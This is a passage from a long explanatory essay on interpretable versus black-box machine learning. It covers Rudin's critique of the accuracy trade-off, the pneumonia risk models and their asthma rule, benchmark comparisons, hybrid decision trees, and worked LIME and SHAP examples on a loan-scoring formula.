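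DARPA set this goal because its managers expected the two aims to conflict. Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and they illustrate it with a chart. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is at one end of the chart, with the highest performance and the least explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are at the other end.

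The programme had three strategies. The first was to change neural networks so that they learned features people could recognize, or to train a second network to generate explanations. The second was to develop better interpretable models. The third was to experiment on a trained black-box model and infer a simpler model from its behaviour, as LIME does.

Only the last strategy is certain to preserve the original model's performance, but the explanation loses accuracy instead. Gunning and Aha note that the second network could similarly generate explanations without identifying the features that the original network had used. In one of their illustrations, the system explains that a picture shows a cat because "it has fur, whiskers, claws". A network trained to write captions could produce that sentence for almost any cat, whatever features the first network had used.

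When the programme ended in 2021, its managers reported some evidence that explainability can improve performance. A system that learns to produce explanations along with its answers has more information to learn from, so it may form a better internal representation of the subject. The managers acknowledged that this might not always hold, but saw it as a reason for hope. They also concluded that there was no universal solution, since different users need different explanations. According to DARPA slides published by the National Academies, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, and explanations improved their work only when the task was difficult enough.

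The evidence about performance suggests that a neural network can become more accurate by learning to explain its outputs, but the network may still be opaque, and its explanations may not be faithful. The evidence provides little information about whether a model that people can read directly would be as accurate as one they cannot.

### What the mathematics of the trade-off implies

The trade-off rests on a simple piece of mathematics that nobody disputes. Let F be the set of all models a developer could use, and let G be the interpretable ones among them. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f on new cases. Then

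min R(f) over all f in F ≤ min R(g) over all g in G.

Every model in G is also in F, so a developer searching F can choose the best interpretable model if no other model performs better. In the same way, the tallest person in a country is at least as tall as the tallest person in its capital. Subtracting the left side from the right gives the *gap*, which is never negative.

However, the gap can be zero. Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and someone wants to reproduce the bank's scores with an additive formula. The closest formula by least squares is 2.5 + 35a + 25b, which misses each score by 7.5 points, so there is a gap. But if the aim is only to reproduce the bank's decisions with its threshold at 50, the same formula gets all four right and the gap disappears. It would reappear if the bank lent only to people with exactly one of the two advantages, because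 an additive formula with a single threshold could then get at most three of the four decisions right. So the size of the gap depends on the task and on what counts as an error.

The gap also depends on who has to read the model. A statistician can understand models that most phone customers can't, so G is larger for the statistician and the gap may be smaller.

Developers also do not know which model in a set is best, so they choose one that does well on a limited number of past cases. The chosen model's error is the error of the best model in the set plus a *shortfall*, the extra error that comes from choosing with limited data. A more flexible set usually has a larger shortfall, because it contains more models that fit accidents of the data.

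Suppose the best possible black box would be wrong 10% of the time and the best possible interpretable model 12% of the time. With a few hundred training cases, the shortfalls might be 5 and 2 percentage points. The trained black box is then wrong 15% of the time and the interpretable model 14%, so the interpretable model wins. With far more data, the shortfalls might shrink to 1 point and half a point, and the black box would win by 11% to 12.5%. In general,

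error of trained interpretable model − error of trained black box = gap + (shortfall of interpretable model − shortfall of black box).

The gap is never negative, but the part in brackets can be negative enough to outweigh it. A hospital or a bank therefore can't use the mathematics to predict which of two trained models will be more accurate, though DARPA's chart compares methods as if this were possible.

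### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin objects to the assumption that black boxes must be more accurate, not to the claim that they sometimes are. She is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions based on structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past offences. She writes that once such data are properly prepared, complicated models often perform no better than simple ones.

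She reprints DARPA's chart and calls it fictional. It has no data behind it and no units on its axes. It is also unclear which algorithms it compares, and she asks whether it would be fair to judge interpretable models by setting a 1984 decision-tree method against a 2018 neural network. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", so they might not dispute much of this. Still, the graph is a weak basis for the assumptions of a four-year research programme.

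Rudin also objects that such a chart is based on a single fixed dataset. In practice, analysts use a model's results to find problems in the data, fix them and try again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more. The team's most accurate models were small and used meaningful features.

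This is a good argument, and it is consistent with the inequality above, which compares models trained for the same task on the same features. But the argument also partly supports post hoc methods, because an imperfect explanation of a black box can reveal a bad column in a table. Rudin herself writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem with the word "portable".

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a computer-generated model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two are similarly accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

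The comparison suggests that COMPAS is poor value, but it is weaker evidence about the trade-off. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example mostly shows that keeping a model secret does not make it more accurate. She also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones. These studies bear more directly on the trade-off, although all methods will perform similarly on a task if the available data contain little that helps predict the outcome.

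COMPAS better illustrates how complexity can harm a model in use. Rudin notes that if the people filling in its form get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Not every mistake changes a decision, but a test on clean data would miss the ones that do.

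Credit scoring offers Rudin a fairer comparison. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition, which Adadi and Berrada mention as a sign of industry's interest in the subject. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

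### Whether a post hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin's second argument is that explaining a black box does not make it safe. It builds on her claim, which Páez takes up, that such explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect explanation could replace the black box. If a surrogate model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

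Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well without describing how the model computes them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. A model that used only age and criminal history could therefore produce the same pattern.

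Rudin is right about surrogates, but not every post hoc explanation is a surrogate. The bank can truthfully tell the approved applicant that it would have refused the loan if either advantage had been missing. Anyone with access to the formula can check this by running it. The statement is true even though it leaves out most of the formula. Her argument shows that a post hoc explanation must be incomplete, and that a surrogate which differs from its model must be wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that everything a person can say about a black box is wrong.

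Rudin has a separate objection to what-if statements. Any of several changes would usually reverse a decision, and the most useful one to mention is the one the applicant would find easiest. Saving money is easier than finding a better job for some applicants and harder for others, and the lender seldom knows which. This criticism is fair, but it concerns the statements' usefulness rather than their truth, and it applies to interpretable models as well. A bank with a fully readable formula still has to decide which change to mention, unless it gives the applicant the whole formula.

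### The argument from many equally accurate models

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. For many datasets, very different methods reach nearly the same accuracy. She calls the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand, and choosing that model would reduce accuracy only slightly on those data.

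A difference of that size is often too small to matter or even to detect. On a test set of 1,000 cases, chance typically moves the measured accuracy of an 85%-accurate model up or down by about one percentage point.

The weak step in Rudin's argument is the word "probably", as she acknowledges. She writes that she suspects large Rashomon sets are common, and that interpretable models should exist in many fields if the theory holds. But a large set may not contain an interpretable model. For example, many neural networks can recognize dogs in photographs about equally well, yet no short list of rules about individual pixels can match them. The argument depends on whether simple models can approximate some member of the set, which researchers have to find out for each task.

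Having so many good models also has a drawback, because they can disagree about individuals. A bank's model might refuse an applicant whom another, equally accurate model would have approved. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but a refused applicant could reasonably ask why the bank picked the one that refused her.

### The labour that interpretable models take

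An obvious reply to Rudin is that accurate interpretable models are hard to build, and she agrees. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what would make a model readable and prepare meaningful features. A computer then has to search an enormous number of possible models. For rule lists like the one she compares with COMPAS, the search looks for the model with the smallest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

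The number λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules is wrong 34% of the time and a list of ten is wrong 32% of the time. Their totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the computer chooses the shorter list, even though it is two percentage points less accurate on the training data.

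Somewhat ironically, this formula explicitly trades accuracy for simplicity. Rudin could answer that the formula measures accuracy on the training data, and that the shorter list may do just as well on new cases. That is true, but whether the shorter list does as well has to be checked each time.

Searching by hand is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding, removing and rounding its terms. Better algorithms help a good deal, and Rudin's found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. But they don't supply expert knowledge, and many organizations have nobody trained to build such models. Rudin answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model when the decision is about bail or surgery. This seems right for a court system or a large hospital, but less obviously so for a small lender.

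Companies also have a financial reason to avoid interpretable models. They can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but hardly anyone would pay repeatedly for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin therefore suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This has much to recommend it, since it would produce the measurements that DARPA's chart lacked.

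It would also help with a problem Rudin identifies in research. Journals and conferences prefer papers that report large improvements, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She uses this to explain why complex models look better than they are. But researchers who develop interpretable models have the same incentive, and her own evidence comes largely from projects she worked on.

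### Images and text

Rudin's argument is harder to make for images and text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a column labelled "age", so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

Rudin's proposed solution is a neural network that classifies images by comparison. During training, it selects parts of the training images as *prototypes*, such as the typical head or feathers of a particular bird. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. The comparisons are part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterward. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they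 were derived from, although they are harder to train.

This is real progress, but it makes only the last part of the path from input to output readable. A person can see that the network rated this bird's throat as similar to that sparrow's, and how much the similarity counted. But the layers that measure similarity are as opaque as before, so the person can't tell whether the rating reflects, for example, the markings or the lighting.

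Text is harder still because no interpretable model comes close to large language models at writing or answering questions. Developers can't simply choose an interpretable model for those tasks.

### Where the dispute stands

Many researchers still take the trade-off for granted. Abusitta, Li and Fung, in *Survey on Explainable AI*, report it as a common belief and note that simple models struggle with images and other noisy data. Others have started to measure the trade-off. For each of many datasets, *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* compares the most accurate black box with the best interpretable model and with a readable surrogate trained to imitate the black box. Including the surrogate is clever because, if it is accurate enough, people can use it in place of the black box, and it then explains its own decisions exactly.

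By 2026 the two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Babic and colleagues defend black boxes but prefer interpretable models where these work. Rudin accepts black boxes in research, for instance to show how accurate a model could be. Defenders of post hoc methods add that a scientist may learn something about nature from an explanation that misses details of the model. That is plausible when the scientist can test the idea by experiment, but it doesn't help someone who has been refused credit.

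For credit decisions in Europe, the law has moved closer to Rudin's position. In 2018 she complained that EU law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The 2025 judgment in CK's case requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied". An inexact explanation is therefore a legal risk for the company as well as a problem for the customer, although the judgment does not require companies to use interpretable models. A lender with a table of borrowers can build both an interpretable model and a black-box model and compare them on new cases to find out what it would give up by using the interpretable one.

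## A pneumonia risk model whose reasons can be read

In the mid-1990s, a large project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers compared readable models with black boxes and chose a less accurate model. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that gives every feature a fixed weight, had 0.77.

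The project team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why and use data from the same project to build a model that is both accurate and readable.

### The asthma rule

The warning came from another model in the project, a set of if-then rules learned from one of the pneumonia datasets. The rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

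The data did contain this pattern. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home without that care, which would leave them at much higher risk than average.

Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had certainly learned the same pattern. Nobody could confirm this by inspecting the networks, but it is a safe inference, because even the logistic regression had learned the pattern and a more flexible model would almost certainly have learned it too.

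The researchers knew several ways to fix how a network handled asthma, such as training it again without the asthma patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Someone could have tested a network for this by changing the entry for pregnancy and watching the output, but only if they had thought to check pregnancy. With logistic regression, a doctor could read the list of weights, notice that asthma's was negative, and change it.

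### Curves in place of weights

A fixed weight is easy to read but crude. In logistic regression, ten more years of age add as much to the score of a 30-year-old as to that of an 80-year-old, unless someone first divides age into ranges by hand. A *generalized additive model* replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of features, which gives

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

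Here p is the predicted probability of death, and g turns it into *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives a score for every value of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a table that gives a score for every combination of values of two features, and people can view it as a coloured grid.

The scoring sheets that Rudin recommends are also additive models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scoring systems are a kind of linear model, and linear models are a kind of additive model.

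The computer learns the curves by *boosting*, which means correcting its remaining errors in many small steps. It starts with flat curves. It then fits a very small decision tree to the current errors using only one feature, such as age, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for the other features and repeats the process many times. The finished age curve is the sum of many trees that each use only age, so it is still a single line on a graph. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features in each tree, so nobody can draw their sum this way.

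After fitting the curves, the computer chooses the pair terms. It looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors, ranks them, and keeps as many as improve predictions on data held back from training. The pneumonia data have 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The final model has 46 curves and 10 pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

For the loan formula, the first stage gives the closest additive formula, 2.5 + 35a + 25b. Its scores are 7.5 points too low for applicants with both advantages or neither, and 7.5 points too high for applicants with exactly one. The second stage adds a table with four cells that corrects these errors and reproduces the bank's scores exactly.

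The team trained the pneumonia model 100 times on random samples of the patients and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the influence of chance patterns in the data, and the spread among the 100 versions provides error bars for each curve. The best-known software for building such models is now the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM).

### An invented patient

Suppose an 82-year-old with asthma arrives breathing fast, with a normal temperature and a high level of urea nitrogen in the blood, which can be a sign of kidney damage or heart failure. In the scores below, the baseline and the score for age match the published ones, and the rest are invented. Any term not listed is zero.

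| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age: 82 | +0.20 |
| Breathing rate: fast | +0.60 |
| Blood urea nitrogen: high | +0.50 |
| Temperature: normal | −0.10 |
| Asthma: yes | −0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **−1.30** |

The predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^1.30), or about 21%. The baseline alone corresponds to 10%. The table is a completely faithful explanation because it shows the whole calculation.

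A doctor who reads it will object to the asthma score. Setting that score to zero raises the total to −0.90 and the risk to 29%. The doctor could also redraw the term so that asthma adds 0.40, which makes the total −0.50 and the risk 38%. If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 25%, either edit changes the decision from outpatient care to admission. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can remove one without biasing the predictions as a whole.

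The sum is easier to follow than the probability. Removing the asthma score adds 0.40 to the total of every patient with asthma. That increase raises this patient's risk by about 8 percentage points, but it would raise the risk of a patient with a total of −4.00 only from 1.8% to 2.7%.

The editor also has little data for choosing the right number, because the records are of asthma patients treated in intensive care and reveal little about how they would have fared at home. Zero is safer than −0.40, but it still means that asthma adds no risk in the model.

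### What else the curves revealed

In the real model, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the earlier researchers had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, may get care sooner and get more of it, and they recommend investigating this before editing the terms. These findings support the 1990s decision, because there do seem to have been other patterns to worry about.

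The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because of how the rates were recorded. In 91% of cases the heart rate was entered as 0, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 for every normal rate. Rudin has discoveries like this in mind when she says that readable models help people correct their data.

A second model in the paper, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, is harder to inspect because it has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody is likely to study them all, so the team sorts them by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top of the list includes 19 hospital stays in the past year. The list is a good explanation for the patient's doctor, but it is less useful as a safety check, because doctors could miss a harmful term that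 never came near the top of the lists they looked at. A term that wrongly lowers risk, as asthma did, would be at the bottom.

### Why a readable term is not a cause

The asthma score correctly describes how asthma changes the model's prediction, but not how asthma affects people. Caruana and colleagues stress that their models are based on correlation, although it is tempting to read the curves as causal. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model could change the curves for other features.

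In the age curve, for example, risk is flat until 50, climbs steeply from the mid-60s, and makes small jumps at 67 and 86. The curve doesn't show what causes these jumps. The first might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or it might be chance variation in the data.

What-if statements based on such a model can therefore be true and still be bad advice. In the readmission model, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year have a lower predicted risk than patients with a few. Many of the patients with 100 to 200 visits are on dialysis, so they come in once or twice a week and receive regular care. The hospital could truthfully tell someone that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they had made 150 visits, but making those visits would not make that person healthier.

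To decide whether to admit a patient, a hospital needs to know the patient's risk of death if sent home. The model instead predicts the risk of death under the care that similar patients received. Any feature that affected their care may therefore have a misleading score, and doctors will only catch the scores that look wrong to them.

Even as a description of the model, a term depends partly on convention. In the bank's formula, a high income is worth 20 points, plus 30 more for people with long employment. In the version with the four-cell table, it is worth 35 points, plus or minus the table's adjustment. The two versions give identical scores. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) reviews several forms of this ambiguity and argues for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

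Caution is sensible, especially when two features nearly always occur together and the data can't show which of them should get the points. But the convention affects neither the total score nor how much the total changes when one feature changes. Under any convention, switching asthma from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the pneumonia model's predicted risk.

### What readability cost in the two hospital studies

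The pneumonia dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For readmission, they trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
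| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia ranking is uncertain, because with a few thousand test patients, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.01. Still, there is no sign that readability lowered performance relative to these two black boxes.

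The table omits the neural network, the black box in the story. Caruana and colleagues say only that the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model. The abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also reports that the new model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. The much larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, came from a different dataset, for which the paper reports no additive model.

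AUC is also an imperfect guide to which model a hospital should choose. Patients with asthma in both the training and test data had received intensive care, so a model that rates them as low-risk ranks them accurately. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the measured AUC slightly and make the model safer.

### A benchmark of sixteen interpretable models

Results from two medical datasets are weak evidence about other tasks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The datasets came from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and to answer a yes-or-no question in the other 79. The team counts sixteen models, nine for numbers and seven for yes-or-no questions, but four methods are in both groups, so there are twelve different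 methods. They range from linear regression and small decision trees to EBMs and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data.

The team split each dataset in four different ways, each time using half for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. It also ran a harder test in which the test cases differed from the training cases. For numbers, it left a quarter of the range out of training and tested the model on that quarter.

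EBMs ranked first at predicting numbers, though their raw scores did not differ significantly from those of symbolic regression. Symbolic regression came next, along with regression on squares and products of the features and additive models built from neural networks. Plain linear models, decision trees and a method that predicts from the most similar past cases did worse.

On yes-or-no questions, which include both hospital tasks, EBMs had only a slight advantage. Naive Bayes, an old method, was clearly worse than the rest, whose results overlapped too much to rank. The team also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlapped. This worked for tasks that involve predicting a number but failed for yes-or-no questions, where the team advises trying several models.

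Each of the better methods had weaknesses. EBMs did worse on datasets with many features and few cases. Symbolic regression did worse on larger datasets, probably because its bias toward short formulas made it miss finer patterns. A method that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method at similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long.

Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their results help someone choose among readable models but don't show how much performance, if any, is lost by not using a black box. They cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and performance.

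### Against strong black boxes

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they considered realistic and sound, and compared EBMs with 15 other kinds of model, including the best boosted trees and neural networks available at the time.

They rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a model 400 points ahead is expected to win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The best EBM scored 1,292, the best boosted trees 1,532 and the best neural network 1,569. At those ratings, the network should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. The best random forest scored 1,201, so the EBM stayed ahead of it, as the additive model had on the pneumonia data.

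Ratings show how often a model loses, but a hospital would also want to know by how much. Erickson and colleagues calculate the percentage by which the lowest error on each dataset is below a given model's error. The average was 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for the leading network. On yes-or-no questions, they define error as 1 minus the AUC. If the pneumonia model fell short by the EBM's average amount, a better model could raise the AUC from 0.858 to about 0.878. That gain is modest, but about as large as the neural networks' gain over logistic regression on the same data.

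Some of this gap may be an artefact of the method. The lowest error on each dataset is the best of dozens of entries, picked with hindsight, so it partly reflects luck. The models also used each dataset as it was, which Rudin would object to, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that preparing better features could change the ranking. On the other hand, the EBM's 1,292 is for a blend of several versions with different settings, and it scored 1,236 with a single choice of settings.

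Since then the black boxes have improved. The strongest are now *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table, usually without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten entries on the same benchmark are all either such models or automated systems that build a predictor from the data. *TabAbax* (November 2026) lists 99 entries for the 51 datasets. The best boosted trees of 2025 were on average 8.3% behind the lowest error at the time, and are 17.1% behind in this list. The EBM's gap must have grown too, because new entries can only reduce the lowest error on a dataset.

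The claim that readable models match black boxes on tabular data was therefore easier to defend in 2015 or 2018 than it is now. It may still hold for a particular hospital or bank, since these figures are averages over very different tasks. But a developer who compares an EBM only with a random forest or boosted trees leaves out the best black box available.

### Passing the hard cases to a black box

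A developer who does find a gap can combine both kinds of model. A *partially interpretable* model uses readable rules for the easy cases and passes the rest to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, build such models from decision trees.

Since a decision tree gives the same answer to every case it sorts into the same group, it can hand over whole groups at a time. In the simplest version of the method, a computer grows an ordinary tree and then passes a group to the black box if

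(black box's error rate in the group) + λ < (tree's error rate in the group).

λ is the penalty for giving up a readable decision. If the tree is wrong on 20% of the cases in a group and the black box on 5%, the computer passes the group to the black box when λ is below 0.15, the difference between the two error rates. As λ rises, fewer cases go to the black box, until the tree keeps nearly all of them. Because the tree determines which cases to pass on, people can read that step too.

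Schwartz and colleagues compared trees designed from the start to pass cases to a black box with ordinary trees adapted to do so afterwards. The methods' average scores on 15 real datasets were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, although the researchers had expected the trees designed for the task to do better. They also proved that if the black box's mistakes are spread evenly over the cases and the ordinary tree is the best one possible, the adapted tree is at most 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the ideal design.

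Their results for a dataset of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, show how accuracy rises with the share passed on.

| Share passed to the black box | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83.0% |
| 46% | 90.9% |
| 70% | 93.6% |
| 100% | 94.7% |

Raising the share of emails passed on from 20% to 46% gains almost 8 points of accuracy, while passing on the last 30% gains about 1. Nearly full accuracy seems at first to require giving up readable decisions for more than two thirds of the emails.

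This overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. In this test, the tree was given only whether each number, such as the frequency of a word, was above or below the median, while the black box was trained on the exact numbers. In another test, Schwartz and colleagues gave the trees exact numbers and tuned them carefully. Averaged over all shares passed on, accuracy on the emails was between 94% and 95%, compared with about 87% in the first test. The tuned trees may be larger and harder to read, but much of the loss seems to have come from the coarse inputs.

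The drop in accuracy is also unusually steep for the emails. Across the 15 datasets, adapted ordinary trees averaged 85.4% accuracy when they had to handle at least a quarter of the cases themselves, and 83.9% when they had to handle at least three quarters.

On FICO's home-equity loan data, used in the 2018 competition, an ordinary tree that decided every case was right 69.6% of the time, and the black box was right 73.0%. A tree designed to pass some cases on reached 71.7% by passing on about 18% of them, which closed more than half of the gap. This result doesn't contradict Rudin's claim that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on these data, because an additive model can make finer distinctions than a tree that splits only at medians.

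The same approach works to some extent for images. Schwartz and colleagues trained a tree to identify 200 species of bird from 112 features that people can recognize, such as a black bill or a grey back. The tree identifies one photograph as a green kingfisher but passes another, of a belted kingfisher, to the black box, because their paths split at the question about a grey back. The tree classified 57% of the photographs itself, and the black box handled the rest. Together they were as accurate as an existing system that used a small neural network in place of the tree. However, separate neural networks supply the 112 features, so a person can check the path from "black bill" to "green kingfisher" but not how a network decided that the bill was black.

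Hybrid models explain some decisions more fully than others. If a bank used one, an applicant whose case the tree decided would get an exact and fairly short line of reasoning. An applicant whose case went to the black box could learn which answers had sent it there, but not why the black box refused the loan. These would tend to be applicants for whom simple rules work badly, and they may have the most reason to contest the result. Under the judgment in CK's case, the bank would still have to give them an explanation, and it would have to get one from the black box.

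## Rebuilding a black box from its attributions

When a bank's black box turns down an applicant, the bank can get an explanation by computing *attributions*, numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to that output. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are post hoc, so the numbers may be a poor account of what the model did. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes testing explanations directly by trying to rebuild the model's outputs from the explanation alone.

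### LIME and its altered copies

LIME, the tool that produced Steve's rationalization, fits a simple model near a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. A computer makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from an email or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation is the simple model g with the smallest value of

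L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

f is the black box and x is the case to explain. The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ shows in ones and zeros which features remain in each copy. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits how many features appear in the explanation.

Take the loan applicant with both a high income and long employment, who scores 70. There are only four versions of this applicant, counting the unaltered one. Suppose a LIME-style fit gives them these weights:

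| Version | Bank's score | Weight | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advantages | 70 | 1 | 66.7 |
| High income only | 30 | 0.5 | 36.7 |
| Long employment only | 20 | 0.5 | 26.7 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.25 | −3.3 |

The best linear fit is −3.3 + 40a + 30b, so the explanation is 40 points for income and 30 for employment.

Someone has to choose the weights, and the slopes depend on that choice even though the bank's formula stays the same. With equal weights, the slopes would be 35 and 25. If the altered versions counted for almost nothing, the slopes would approach 50 and 40.

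LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This is a good reason to distrust the program, despite its accuracy.

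Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest measuring how well LIME's simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

### SHAP and the order of the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP from game theory, where the *Shapley value* is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The computer starts from a reference output and adds the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which features are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The attribution of feature i is

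φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output from adding i to S.

With two features there are only two orders. Compared with an applicant who has neither advantage and scores 10, the calculation is:

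| Order | Income adds | Employment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| Employment first | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| **Average** | **35** | **25** |

The two averages add up to 60, the difference between 70 and 10. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They prove that SHAP is the only additive method that combines it with two other reasonable properties, which are that a missing feature gets zero and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The LIME-style fit lacks local accuracy because it gives the applicant 66.7 points instead of 70. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's procedure produce Shapley values. These weights force the fit to be exact for both the applicant and the reference, which gives 35 and 25 again in the loan example.

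Shapley values are unique only for a given reference, which someone has to choose, and different references can give the same applicant different but equally correct values. Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common and the bank compares this one with the average score of 32.5. The attributions are then 21.25 for income and 16.25 for employment. If the bank instead compares the applicant with a high earner who has just started work, the attributions are 0 for income and 40 for employment.

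### What a counterfactual adds

Neither the LIME-style list nor the Shapley list shows that the applicant needed both advantages.

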